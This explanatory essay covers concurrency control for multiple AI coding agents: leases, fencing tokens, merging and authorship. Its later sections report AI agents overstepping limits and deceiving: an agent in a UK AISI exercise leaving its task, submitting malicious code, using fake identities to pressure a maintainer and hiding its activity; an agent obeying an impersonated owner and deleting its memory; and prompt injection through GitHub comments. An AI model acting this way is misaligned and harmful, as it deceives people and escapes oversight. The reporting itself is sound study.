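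*S-Bus* instead reconstructs the read set from network traffic. The server logs every item an agent fetches. But agents often rely on something they fetched many steps earlier. In one experiment, only 26.1% of the items that influenced a step had been fetched during that step. The server therefore has to keep its log for the whole session, which raises coverage to 99.8% of the items that agents say they used.

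Asking the agents what they used would be simpler, but their answers are unreliable. A language-model judge concluded that agents had not really used 32% of the items they listed, and a human annotator said 49%. These figures do not count items that agents used but did not list. Listing too much is safer than listing too little, because it causes unnecessary refusals rather than missed conflicts.

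*S-Bus* also had four agents design a data pipeline together. Each agent wrote one part and read all four. Without the version check, 590 of 639 writes (92%) were based on an outdated version of another part. With the check, none of the 638 writes were, which is expected because the server rejects such writes. The 92% is more informative because it shows how much outdated work can be accepted without anyone noticing. The experiment did not measure whether the check led to better designs.

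In another experiment, where all the agents wrote to one shared text, the check seems to have made contradictions more common. A language-model judge found them in all the texts produced with the check and in 85.6% of those produced without it. Without the check, later writes erased earlier ones, which removed some of the contradictions. When the check refused an agent's write, the agent retried until its contribution was in, so a text could include everyone's contribution and recommend two different databases.

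### Merging whatever the agents wrote

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, lets each participant change its own copy of some data and merges the changes automatically. The merge rule gives the same result whatever order the changes arrive in, so any two copies that have received the same changes are identical. The simplest example is a list of labels that agents can only add to. If A adds "urgent" and B adds "database", every copy ends up with both labels. If two agents insert text at the same point, the rule keeps both insertions and puts them in the same order in every copy. A field that can hold only one value, such as a ticket's owner, is harder to merge, and the usual rule keeps the last write and discards the others.

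Pugachev tested this approach in CodeCRDT, with up to five agents building small web applications. The agents did each of six tasks 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence, for 600 trials in total. The copies always converged. Whether working in parallel saved time depended on the task. Parallel agents built a tic-tac-toe game 21.1% faster (36 seconds instead of 45) but took 39.4% longer to build a program that visualises algorithms (93 seconds instead of 66).

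Pugachev points out that the parallel agents wrote nearly three times as much code for the visualiser as the sequential agents, and were faster per character on five of the six tasks. The extra code helps explain the slowdown, but the user still had to wait longer for a working program. The sequential agents used the same merging system, so the trials don't show how merging compares with locks or version checks.

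Some of the merged programs declared the same thing twice or used mismatched types, even though their copies were identical. Pugachev estimates from a sample of 60 runs that 5–10% had such conflicts, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the true rate is unclear.

CodeCRDT also uses merging to settle claims on tasks, which is riskier. An agent writes its name next to a task, waits 50 milliseconds, and starts work if its name is still there. But 50 milliseconds is the median time a change takes to reach the other agents, so about half take longer. Suppose A writes its name, and 45 milliseconds later B writes its own because A's change hasn't reached it yet. Five milliseconds after that, A still sees its own name and starts. The merge then keeps B's name, and B starts too. All the copies soon show B as the task's owner,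 but A is already working on it.

### A clean merge and a broken program

Git also merges text, but it leaves conflicts to be resolved when both sides have changed the same lines. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merges for over 107,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from coding agents and found such conflicts in 27.67% of them. These conflicts are easier to spot than the two other kinds that *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes from them: build conflicts, where the text merges cleanly but the program does not compile, and semantic conflicts, where the program compiles but behaves incorrectly.

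*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a semantic conflict. A program reads prices from a database. Agent A adds a cache, which stores recently used prices, and changes the existing update function to clear a price from the cache whenever that price changes. Agent B, working from the old code, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But if someone looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100 from the cache.

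A's cache works only if every price update clears it, but B's function updates prices without clearing it. Git cannot detect this conflict because it compares lines of text, and the two agents changed different lines. A check on B's read set would have helped. B had presumably read the file that A changed, so the platform would have rejected B's write, and B would have seen the cache when it reread the file.

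It is hard to say how often this happens with parallel agents whose work nobody has reviewed. Xia and colleagues built tasks in which one change alters a function that the other relies on, and 105 of 108 merged programs failed, but these tasks were designed to break. They also ran agents on 417 pairs of real changes from the history of Django, a web framework, and only one of 834 runs failed because of the merge. Those changes had already been through review, where people may have removed any clashes.

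Sometimes the requests themselves conflict. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents separate requests that affected the same code. In some pairs, the obvious ways of meeting the two requests were incompatible, although a careful solution could satisfy both. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that saw both requests satisfied them 62% of the time, but two agents unaware of each other did so only 16% of the time. When the two changes only had to fit together, success fell from 86% with one agent to 57% with two. Letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and did not follow it.

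Agents that took turns on the same code succeeded in about half of the cases. At best, concurrency control makes parallel agents as good as agents that take turns, and those can still undo each other's work.

### Dividing the work instead

Agents might not need concurrency control if the work is divided well and each agent has a separate copy of the repository. Cursor moved toward this approach after its trouble with the shared file. In the design Lin describes, planner agents split the project into tasks and can hand parts of it to subplanners. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy without talking to other workers, and reports back to the planner. Hundreds of workers pushed to the same branch with few conflicts, and the system reached about 1,000 commits an hour.

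This is good evidence that division helps, but the system still had concurrency control, since workers had to merge their changes with everyone else's when they pushed. Cursor at first assigned merging to an integrator agent, then removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Lin also accepted a small, steady rate of errors, because requiring a perfect program at every commit nearly stopped work. That trade is reasonable for code that somebody will test and fix before release, but it would be a poor one for ticket 17, where the migration changes a live database.

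Planners could also conflict with one another. Cursor later had its old and new systems rebuild the database program SQLite. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the old system accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts in two hours, including 7,771 in a single file. Planners that did not know about one another had built the same thing in different places. The new system stayed below 1,000 conflicts, but it made about 70 times fewer commits, which may explain much of the difference.

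Cursor's improvements included shared documents for design decisions, a neutral agent to resolve conflicts, and a new version control system. Cursor says it built the version control system partly because every change passes through it, so collisions show up there first.

Liu and colleagues found similar limits to dividing the work. Their manager had instructions to give engineers separate files, but 21.7% of first-round tasks still overlapped with another engineer's files with four engineers, and 35.1% with eight. A stricter division would not have prevented the canary race either, because the agents were already writing to different things. It is also impossible to give each agent its own copy of a live cluster or a customer database.

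A simpler way to avoid conflicts is to use one agent. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, let a main agent delegate parts of randomly chosen programming projects to parallel helpers. Delegating raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well. Helpers were more useful on hard projects, partly because they checked the program more thoroughly.

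### Whose write is it?

Locks, version checks and merging all rely on the assumption that each write comes from the agent it names. *S-Bus* makes this assumption explicit. An agent identifies itself by putting its name in the request, and the safety proof assumes that agents do not forge requests. A check on the sender is planned but not yet implemented.

Without such a check, C could pose as A, request the release of A's lock, and edit the file while A is still working on it. C could also submit a change as A. The version check will accept the change if C has read the newest version, because it doesn't verify who the writer is. A CRDT would copy the forged change to everyone.

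STORM's comments have the same weakness. Each begins with the name of the engineer who wrote the code below it, but the engineers type these names themselves. They also have instructions to leave one another's code alone unless their task requires a change, so C could protect faulty code by putting A's name on it.

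## Leases, expiry and fencing tokens

If agent A claims ticket 17 with a lock file and then crashes, the file stays in the repository and no other agent takes the ticket. Agent B could delete the file, but it cannot tell a crashed agent from one waiting for a long reply from its model, because neither writes anything. A lease deals with this by setting a time limit in advance. Unless A renews its claim before the limit, the platform may give the ticket to another agent.

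*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for files that a workstation copied from a server so that it didn't have to fetch them each time. With each copy, the server granted a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which it would not change the file without the workstation's approval. To install a new version, the server asked every workstation that held a lease on the file for approval. If one did not answer, the server waited for that workstation's lease to run out, so a crashed workstation could delay a change by ten seconds at most.

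Short leases limit the delay after a crash, but holders have to renew them more often. In the system that Gray and Cheriton measured, leases of ten seconds kept the server's load within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never expired. Ten seconds was plenty for a workstation that read files about once a second, but agents work much more slowly.

### How long the holder may work

No two clocks run at exactly the same rate, so A has to stop slightly before its lease ends. Suppose that each clock counts between 1 − r and 1 + r seconds for every true second, and that the platform grants a lease of length L. The worst case combines a fast clock on the platform with a slow one at A:

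1. The platform's clock may reach L after only L/(1 + r) of true time.
2. In that time, A's clock may advance by only (1 − r) × L/(1 + r).
3. A must therefore finish before its own clock has counted L(1 − r)/(1 + r).

With a ten-minute lease and an error of at most 1% in each clock, A has 9 minutes and 48 seconds. With an error of at most 10%, it has 8 minutes and 11 seconds. A fast clock at A or a slow one on the platform is harmless, as Gray and Cheriton point out, because it only makes A stop earlier than necessary. The two clocks need to measure durations with a known maximum error, but they don't have to show the same time of day.

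A should start counting before it sends its request, since it doesn't know exactly when the platform granted the lease. Suppose A sends the request at 10:00:00, the platform grants it at 10:00:05 and the reply arrives at 10:00:20. If A counted ten minutes from the reply, it would stop 15 seconds too late even with perfect clocks. Counting from the request is always safe, and in this example it makes A stop five seconds early.

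A finishes in time only if the platform carries out A's last write by the deadline. Sending the write by then is not enough, because the network may delay it.

### A ten-minute lease and a fifteen-minute model call

| Time | What happens on ticket 17 |
| :- | :- |
| 10:00 | A takes a ten-minute lease, reads the migration file and sends its model a long prompt. |
| 10:10 | The lease expires while A's harness is still waiting for the model. |
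| 10:11 | B takes a new lease, reads the same file and starts work. |
| 10:14 | B saves its migration. |
| 10:15 | A's model replies, and A saves its own version over B's. |

B's work was lost even though the lease service worked correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same failure. When a lease expires, the scheduler may reassign the task while the old worker is still running. In this case, A never detected that it had lost the ticket.

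A longer lease makes this less likely but extends the wait after a crash. *Token Coherence* (2026), which describes a system for sharing documents among agents, gives an agent the right to write for 30 seconds by default. If the agent hasn't committed its change by then, the system treats it as crashed and goes back to the last committed version. This protects the document, but the system can also discard a valid change that the model was still generating. *Token Coherence* gives no formula for how often this would happen, since that depends on how long models take to respond.

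As a rough model, suppose a round of work takes five minutes on average and durations follow an exponential distribution, in which most rounds are short and a few are very long. The chance that a round outlasts a lease of L minutes is then e^(−L/5).

| Lease | Rounds that outlast it | Longest wait after a crash |
| :- | -: | -: |
| 30 seconds | 90% | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 14% | 10 minutes |
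| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 0.0006% | 60 minutes |

Renewal avoids most of this trade-off. The model can't renew a lease while it is generating a reply, but the harness is an ordinary program and can renew it every minute or two while it waits. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a lock service used inside Google that works this way. A library in each client program keeps a renewal request open at the server almost all the time, and each reply normally extends the lease by 12 seconds. If the lease expires by the library's own cautious estimate, the library blocks the program's calls to Chubby and tries to reconnect for another 45 seconds before giving up.

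With renewal, a 15-minute model call alone is no longer a problem. But renewals only show that the harness is running. If A's model is repeating steps without making progress, the harness can keep renewing the lease for hours, leaving ticket 17 as stuck as it was with the lock file. A limit on the total time would free the ticket but would sometimes interrupt an agent that only needed longer.

Renewal also fails when the harness itself pauses, for example because somebody closes the laptop it runs on. Even if the harness checks the time immediately before it writes, the write can still arrive after the lease expires. The distributed-systems researcher Martin Kleppmann (2016) explains that the program may pause between the check and the write, or the network may delay the write after the program has sent it. He cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds,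 and says the database HBase once had exactly this bug. Because the holder can't rule out a late write, whatever receives the write has to refuse it.

### Tokens 33 and 34

The remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the lock service grants a lease. In Kleppmann's example, the tokens are 33 and 34. Applied to ticket 17, it works like this:

1. A takes the lease and receives token 33.
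2. A's lease expires. B takes the next one and receives token 34.
3. B saves its migration and sends 34 along with it. The platform accepts the write and records 34 as the highest token so far.
4. A's model replies, and A sends its version with token 33.
5. The platform compares 33 with 34 and refuses the write.

The last step doesn't use a clock, so the platform will refuse A's write whether A is a second or a week late.

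The platform refuses A's write only if it has already received B's token, though. Suppose A's model replies at 10:13, when B has taken its lease but saved nothing. The highest token the platform has received is still 33, so it accepts A's write, and B continues from an outdated copy of the file. Kleppmann advises using tokens on every access under the lock, which closes this gap. If B sends 34 when it first reads the file, the platform can refuse A from then on.

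Chubby's version of the token, called a sequencer, contains the lock's name, whether the lock is exclusive or shared, and a number that increases each time the lock goes from free to held. A program sends the sequencer with its requests to other servers, such as a file server, which are supposed to reject any request whose sequencer is no longer valid. A server that stays connected to Chubby can check the sequencer against the lock's current state, which would also catch A's write at 10:13. Otherwise, the server can compare it with the newest sequencer it has received, as the platform does in Kleppmann's example.

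Burrows stresses that this requires few changes to an existing system. To choose one main server among several and protect its writes, a programmer adds a statement to take the lock, sends one extra number with each write, and adds an if-statement to the file server that rejects any write whose number is lower than the current one.

For servers that can't check sequencers, Chubby offers a lock-delay. If a holder crashes or becomes unreachable, nobody else can take its lock for a set period of up to a minute, which gives late messages time to arrive. Burrows calls this imperfect. It suits network delays, but a minute would not have helped with ticket 17, where A wrote five minutes after its lease expired.

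Even a platform that checks every token can accept outdated work. Suppose A, after the refusal, asks for a new lease, receives token 35 and submits the text it wrote earlier. The token is valid, so the platform accepts the text, which overwrites B's migration. A language model that has just spent 15 minutes on a change may well try this. The harness should discard work done under a lost lease and make the agent read the file again, or the platform should check versions as well as tokens.

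### The dispute over Redlock

Kleppmann's article criticized Redlock, a method for taking locks with Redis, a program that stores data in memory. A client requests the same lock, with an expiry time, from five separate Redis servers and holds it if at least three grant it quickly enough. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who wrote Redis and designed Redlock, replied the next day on his blog as antirez (2016).

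Kleppmann had two main objections to Redlock. It produces no number that rises with each lock, so a platform cannot recognise a late write. It also relies on clocks to keep two clients from holding the lock at once. Suppose client A obtains the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, and the lock there expires early. Client B can now obtain the lock from servers 3, 4 and 5, so both clients have a majority. In another of Kleppmann's examples, a client pauses while the servers' replies are on their way and resumes after the lock has expired, believing that it holds the lock.

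Sanfilippo answered that last example convincingly. A Redlock client reads the clock before requesting the lock and again after receiving the replies, and gives up if too much time has passed. The client can still pause after the second reading, but so can a client of any lock that expires. On clock jumps, Sanfilippo conceded that Redis should use a clock that nobody can set forward or back. With such a clock, Redlock only needs servers that measure durations with a limited error, the same assumption that Gray and Cheriton made. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a page on Sanfilippo's site, recommends subtracting 1–2% from the lock's duration to allow for this error.

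Sanfilippo's more basic objection was to tokens. He argued that people need locks most when they don't control what they are protecting, such as an outside service or a machine that moves physical objects, and that such things can't check tokens. He said a platform that can refuse late writes hardly needs a strong lock, and a weak one that usually prevents duplicated work would be enough.

Sanfilippo added that Redlock's locks already include a long random value that can serve the same purpose. The agent writes this value into the shared item when it starts, and the platform accepts its final write only if the value is still there. This would have stopped A at 10:15, because B's value would have replaced A's. But random values have no order. If A had stalled before marking the item, it could have come back and replaced B's value with its own, and the platform would then have refused B, the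 rightful holder. Sanfilippo doubted that the order often matters.

Kleppmann acknowledged some good points in the reply but did not change his conclusion. He separates locks for efficiency, where a failure means the same work is done twice, from locks for correctness, where a failure means lost or corrupted data. For efficiency he recommends a single Redis server instead of five. For correctness he wants fencing and a system that doesn't depend on timing. Sanfilippo's weak lock in front of a platform that refuses late writes is close to this second arrangement, and *The Redlock Algorithm* now describes both men as agreeing that fencing gives stronger guarantees where the protected resource supports it.

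Kleppmann's concern is more pressing for AI agents. He had to argue that programs sometimes pause for minutes, but an agent does so whenever a step needs a lot of reasoning. Sanfilippo's point about outside services also applies, because agents send emails and call other companies' services, and a fencing token can't recall an email once it is sent.

### What the platform has to check

A fencing token only works if the platform compares it on every write with the highest token it has seen so far. Most shared workspaces don't make this comparison, so a token there can't block a stale write.

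| Where A writes | Can the platform refuse A's late write? |
| :- | :- |
| Database | Yes, if every update carries the token and a condition that no higher one is on record |
| Git server | Only if somebody adds a check for tokens to the server |
| Ordinary file | No, because the file system checks A's permissions and knows nothing about the lease |
| Comment thread | No, because the thread accepts a comment whenever it arrives |
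| Email or payment | Only if the outside service offers its own check |

Git's usual check on pushes can't replace a fencing token, because it establishes that a writer has the newest text but not whether a later holder has taken over. Git rejects A's push only until A has merged B's changes, and the repository may then contain two migrations for the same ticket.

The owner of a project can add fencing to ordinary files by removing the agents' write permission and making all changes go through a small program that checks tokens. Where no check is possible, the program that assigns work can shut down A's container, but it must confirm that the container has stopped before it gives B the lease. Even then, a write that A has already sent may still arrive.

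Completion marks need the same protection as files. If A posts "done" on ticket 17 at 10:15, other agents may build on A's version even though B now owns the ticket. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing how schedulers handle a completion that arrives after they have given the work to another agent.

### Leases without a record of finished work

A lease stops two agents from working on the same task at the same time, but it does not stop one from repeating work another has finished. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured how much this matters using grite, Sarkar's own issue tracker for agents. Grite needs no server of its own. It stores an event log in Git, merges the agents' copies automatically and offers leases that agents can renew, release or ignore.

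Sarkar ran up to 32 agents on a fixed pool of tasks under three arrangements. With no coordination, agents picked tasks freely. With leases only, an agent had to take a lease on a task before working on it. In the third arrangement, agents also checked a shared record and skipped completed tasks. A separate run created unusually heavy competition for tasks to bring out failures, so its counts aren't comparable with the main run's.

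| Run and measure | No coordination | Leases only | Leases and shared record |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 32 agents: completions that repeated finished work | 78% | 64% | 0% |
| 32 agents: conflicting edits | 410 | 138 | 48 |
| 32 agents: different tasks completed per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |
| Heavy competition: repeated completions | 36 | 180 | 0 |
| Heavy competition: conflicting edits | 104 | 192 | 12 |
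| Heavy competition: series of refused leases | 0 | 128 | 12 |

With 32 agents, leases alone removed two-thirds of the conflicting edits but left most of the repeated work. After one agent finished a task and released its lease, another would lease the same task because nothing showed that it was done. The shared record ended this repetition and more than doubled the number of different tasks completed per round compared with leases alone.

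Under heavy competition, agents with leases repeated five times as much work as agents with no coordination. Sarkar attributes this to leases not recording what is finished. That explains why leases didn't help, but not why repeated work increased. The figures are counts, not percentages, so part of the increase may come from agents with leases completing more work in total.

The agents were scripts, not language models, and the tasks were abstract units that contained no code. The scripts always checked the record and skipped finished tasks, so 0% is close to what the rules guarantee. A language model may overlook the record, or may mark an unfinished task as completed, which would cause other agents to skip it. Sarkar expects the size of the effects to differ with real agents and has not yet measured agents that ignore leases. The experiment does show that mutual exclusion and a record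 of finished work solve different problems, whatever kind of agent does the work.

Sarkar also checked that grite does not lose the record itself. Hundreds of randomly generated sets of events, delivered in random order, always produced identical copies. In a comparison tracker that kept each issue as a whole record, when two agents each added a label, one of the labels disappeared.

### Advisory leases in current tools

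Several tools now offer coding agents leases on files, most of them advisory. *MCP Agent Mail* is a server that gives agents mailboxes and lets them reserve files, for an hour in most of its examples. If an agent asks for files that another agent has reserved, the server grants the new reservation anyway and reports the conflict. Two agents can then hold exclusive reservations on the same file and must resolve the conflict themselves.

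Users can add a guard, a script that Git runs before each commit, to block commits that touch files someone else has reserved. An agent can skip it with Git's `--no-verify` option or by setting an environment variable. The server also releases reservations that seem abandoned because the agent has been inactive and there has been no recent mail, file or Git activity. An agent waiting 15 minutes for its model to respond could also seem abandoned.

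A lease frees files after a crash because it expires, whether or not the platform enforces it. *MCP Agent Mail (Rust)*, the documentation of a newer version, therefore gives a weak reason for advisory reservations when it argues that hard locks would not survive crashed agents. Its better argument is that agents can override an advisory reservation when they have to. Burrows made Chubby's locks advisory for a similar reason, since administrators sometimes need to access locked files to find a fault. Enforcing the locks would also have meant changing all the other services whose data they protected.

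*dibs*, a program from 2026, is stricter. It refuses a claim that overlaps with another agent's. Claims last 30 minutes unless the agent renews them or asks for a different period. The documentation warns that agents become less reliable at following instructions as their context fills up. This fits Cursor's experience of agents that changed a file without taking the lock. *dibs* therefore offers a hook for Claude Code that checks each edit before it happens. If another agent has claimed the file, the hook blocks the edit and tells the model who holds the claim and why. If the hook can't run, the edit goes through.

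With this hook in place, A's late edit at 10:15 would fail as long as B still held its claim. But if B had finished at 10:14 and released the claim, the hook would find no active claim on the file and let A overwrite B's work. *MCP Agent Mail*'s guard also checks only active reservations. A platform with fencing tokens would still refuse A's edit, because it keeps the number 34 after B has finished.

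### Invented tokens and stolen leases

Leases handle agents that are slow or have crashed but not agents that lie, so Gray and Cheriton limited their guarantee to non-Byzantine failures. *dibs* describes its approach as a "cooperative trust model" and not a security boundary.

Suppose agent C invents the token 1,000,000 and sends it with a write to ticket 17. A platform that only compares numbers accepts the write and records a million as the highest token. It then rejects B's 34, and every genuine token after that, until the lock service has granted nearly a million more leases. If C can read B's requests, it can instead copy 34 and write alongside B. A server that checks with the lock service which token is current would reject the invented token but not the copied one.

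C can also impersonate A, because *dibs* takes an agent's name from a command-line option or an environment variable. If A has crashed, C can renew A's lease every 20 minutes to stop other agents from claiming the ticket.

C can also delete the record. *dibs* stores each claim as a small file inside the repository's Git directory, and any program that can write there can remove it. A would keep working within its safe period, with its clock and arithmetic both correct, while C took out a new lease on the same ticket. A's calculation of that period assumed that the platform would keep the lease in place for its full length. Signing the record would expose a false name but would not stop anyone from deleting the file.

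Chubby has better defences because it verifies who its users are. Each lock lists the principals that may take it, and a client can't guess or forge the handle it needs to use the lock. But a client on that list can still take a lock and renew it indefinitely without doing any work.

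## False and ambiguous authorship

Agent C can take over A's lease in `dibs` by typing A's name. Most people would call that spoofing, but they often use the same word for other authorship problems that need different remedies. The line "M: approved, deploy" in ticket 17's thread, which permits the database migration, can mislead its readers in four ways.

| Case | How the line comes about | What readers get wrong |
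| :- | :- | :- |
| False name | C types "M:" in front of its own comment, or changes its display name to M's. | M never posted the line. |
| Shared name | A, B, C and M all post through M's account, and one of them writes the line. | The account is M's, but the writer may be any of the four. |
| Many names | C praises its own migration from three accounts, and M is persuaded and approves. | M did post the line, but all the support M relied on came from C. |
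| True name, borrowed words | A posts the line from its own account because a web page told it to. | A did post the line, but the words came from a stranger. |

Spoofing means making a signal appear to come from a principal that did not send it. Of these cases, the false name fits that definition best. If the platform shows the account behind every comment and every agent checks it, C can no longer pass as M by typing "M:". But agents still can't tell apart four writers who share an account, or see that three accounts belong to C. They can also correctly confirm that A posted the words from the web page without learning that the words came from there.

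### A copied display name

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it. One agent, Ash, refused a researcher's requests for information about other users and said such requests should go to its owner. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to the owner's and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, was still the researcher's.

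The researcher next opened a private channel with Ash under the same copied name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted the researcher as its owner. It followed instructions to delete the files holding its memory, tool settings and character, and the researcher changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. It is less clear whether Ash shut the system down. The case summary lists the shutdown as carried out, but a figure caption describes Ash as only starting to prepare it.

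Discord attached the same user ID to the researcher's messages in both channels, so the information that exposed the trick the first time was still available, but Ash didn't use it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has it in every channel. But Ash could edit its own instructions, and the researcher got it to delete them. It would be safer for the harness to check the ID before the model reads the message, because then nobody could persuade the model to skip the check.

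Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before this attempt worked, and Shapira and colleagues did not document every failure. The case shows that a copied display name can be enough to take over an agent, but it gives no success rate.

A user ID also identifies only an account, and somebody else may be using it. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message. To make sure, they messaged the owner's Discord account and received a reply saying that the sender was still their creator. An impostor using the account would have sent the same reply. The two agents also treated each other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on that one account.

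Accepting the email would have been worse. But Doug and Mira also dismissed the other proof the researcher offered, such as photographs, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have convinced them. They needed a way to reach the owner that did not depend on Discord or on the person making the claim.

### Why Git lets anyone name the author

Agents that share a repository may check Git's history to see who made a change. Each commit contains an author's name and email address, which Git normally copies from settings on the local computer. Anyone can change those settings, or use the `--author` option to name a different author for a single commit. If one agent enters another's name and address, Git records the other agent as the author.

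Git has good reasons to accept any name as the author of a change. It has no central list of users to check names against, and developers often pass changes on to one another, so the person who adds a change to a repository may not have written it. Git therefore records the author and committer separately, and the committer must be able to name somebody else as the author. The committer's name is also free text.

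A server such as GitHub requires a credential to push. The credential shows that the sender may change the branch, but by default the commits don't have to name the sender as their author. GitHub matches each commit to an account by its author email address, so a commit can appear on the site with the name and picture of someone who didn't write it.

A commit's identifier depends on its contents, including the author field, so C can't change that field later without changing the identifier. This protects a false name as well as a true one. To show that it endorses a commit, M has to add something C can't produce, such as a digital signature.

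For ticket 17, an `approved.txt` file committed in M's name is no better evidence of who wrote it than a comment that starts with "M:", because the writer supplies the name in both cases. The account name that GitHub displays above a comment is better evidence because GitHub takes it from the credential the writer used to log in.

### Four writers with one token

That evidence is of little use if everyone uses the same credential. The quickest way for M to give agents access to GitHub is to create a personal access token, a secret string that lets a program act as M, and copy it into every agent's harness. GitHub checks that the token is valid and shows M as the author of whatever the program posts, so readers can't tell A, B, C and M apart.

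Separate tokens for each agent would let M cancel C's access without affecting A and B. But if M creates all of them under M's own account, every comment still appears in M's name.

A comment posted under the wrong account can cause trouble even when no one lies. Suppose B finishes checking the migration and posts "approved, deploy" under M's account, meaning that the tests have passed and the next step is to deploy. A reads the comment as M's permission and runs the migration. This resembles the confusion over `eighth_term`, except that those entries had no author and this comment has a misleading one.

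Sharing an account can also lead people to rely on weaker approval. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it. If B opens a pull request with M's token, GitHub treats M as the author and blocks M's formal approval. M can instead turn off the review requirement and write "approved" in a comment, but any of the agents could write that comment too.

### Several accounts for one agent

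In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, left the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code on GitHub, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

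GitHub displayed the right account above each of the agent's comments, but the agent deceived readers about how many independent people those accounts represented. Suppose a careful reviewer wrongly endorses a bad change one time in five. Three such reviewers judging independently would all endorse it only one time in 125, so three endorsements are strong evidence that the change is good. If one agent controls all three accounts, it can produce three endorsements at will, so they are no evidence. An agent can distort a vote in the same way.

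It also defeats GitHub's ban on approving one's own pull request, because GitHub compares accounts. C can open the pull request from one account and approve it from another if both have the necessary permissions.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These figures cover every kind of unsanctioned action, so they don't show how often agents create fake identities. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

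In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent had already failed at a cybersecurity challenge and could attack an outsider to get further. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs (27%) and influenced a human reviewer in 11. Both numbers might have been higher in longer runs, because the model ran out of context in 153 of the 200. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

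The newer Anthropic models often suspected they were taking an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models have become safer or only better at recognising tests. The rates also come from hacking challenges, and an agent maintaining a database may have much less reason to invent a colleague.

When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles. In one run, it couldn't get a working email account, and a captcha (a test meant to keep programs out) stopped it from registering on GitHub. Making accounts harder to create therefore seems to help on a public site. In a private workspace, the administrator can also issue every account and record which principal holds it. C then can't invent two reviewers, although it may still be able to use other agents' accounts.

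Agents in the AISI exercise also used accounts left by other agents. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Agents in the exercise therefore shared names as well as using multiple names, and anyone judging a shared account by its history would have mixed up the conduct of several agents.

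### Person or program?

Even when an account has a single owner, other agents may misjudge what kind of principal controls it. The maintainer in the AISI incident was a real person, but Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a character the exercise's designers had created. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the situation without internet access and asked the model whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, the model pointed to a `CLAUDE.md` file in the repository, which contains instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. In 83%, it cited the maintainer's profile, which mentioned AI coding tools, and in 45% it cited pull requests the maintainer had opened and merged quickly.

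All of this applies equally to a person who programs with AI assistance. In 2% of its answers, Mythos 5 used an issue or pull request that it had posted itself as evidence that the maintainer was simulated.

The percentages come from repeated questions about one maintainer in one incident, so they don't measure how often agents mistake people for programs in general. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect motivated reasoning, because every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. But the evidence was ambiguous, because when people let coding agents use their accounts, an outsider can't tell from the account name whether a person or a program wrote a comment. M's colleagues would have the same difficulty with ticket 17 if M used an assistant that could post approvals.

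### A true name on someone else's words

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, in order to make the agent act on it. The *Comment and Control* disclosures of 2026 showed that this works on GitHub, where agents acted on text that researchers had put in pull-request titles and comments.

The weakness comes from how a harness builds its prompt. Suppose M sets up an agent to review every new pull request. The harness takes M's instructions, adds the title, description and comments, and sends everything to the model as one text. GitHub records that M wrote the instructions and that a stranger wrote the title. The model may not receive that information, and if it does, it may still follow the stranger's text. The agent then acts with its own account and permissions. If it posts "M: approved, deploy", the record will correctly show that the review agent posted the line,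 but it won't mention the stranger.

Labelling each piece of text with its author would help the model, but the model could still ignore the label. The disclosures establish that the tested agents could fail in this way, but not how often agents encounter such text in normal use or how often they obey it when they do.

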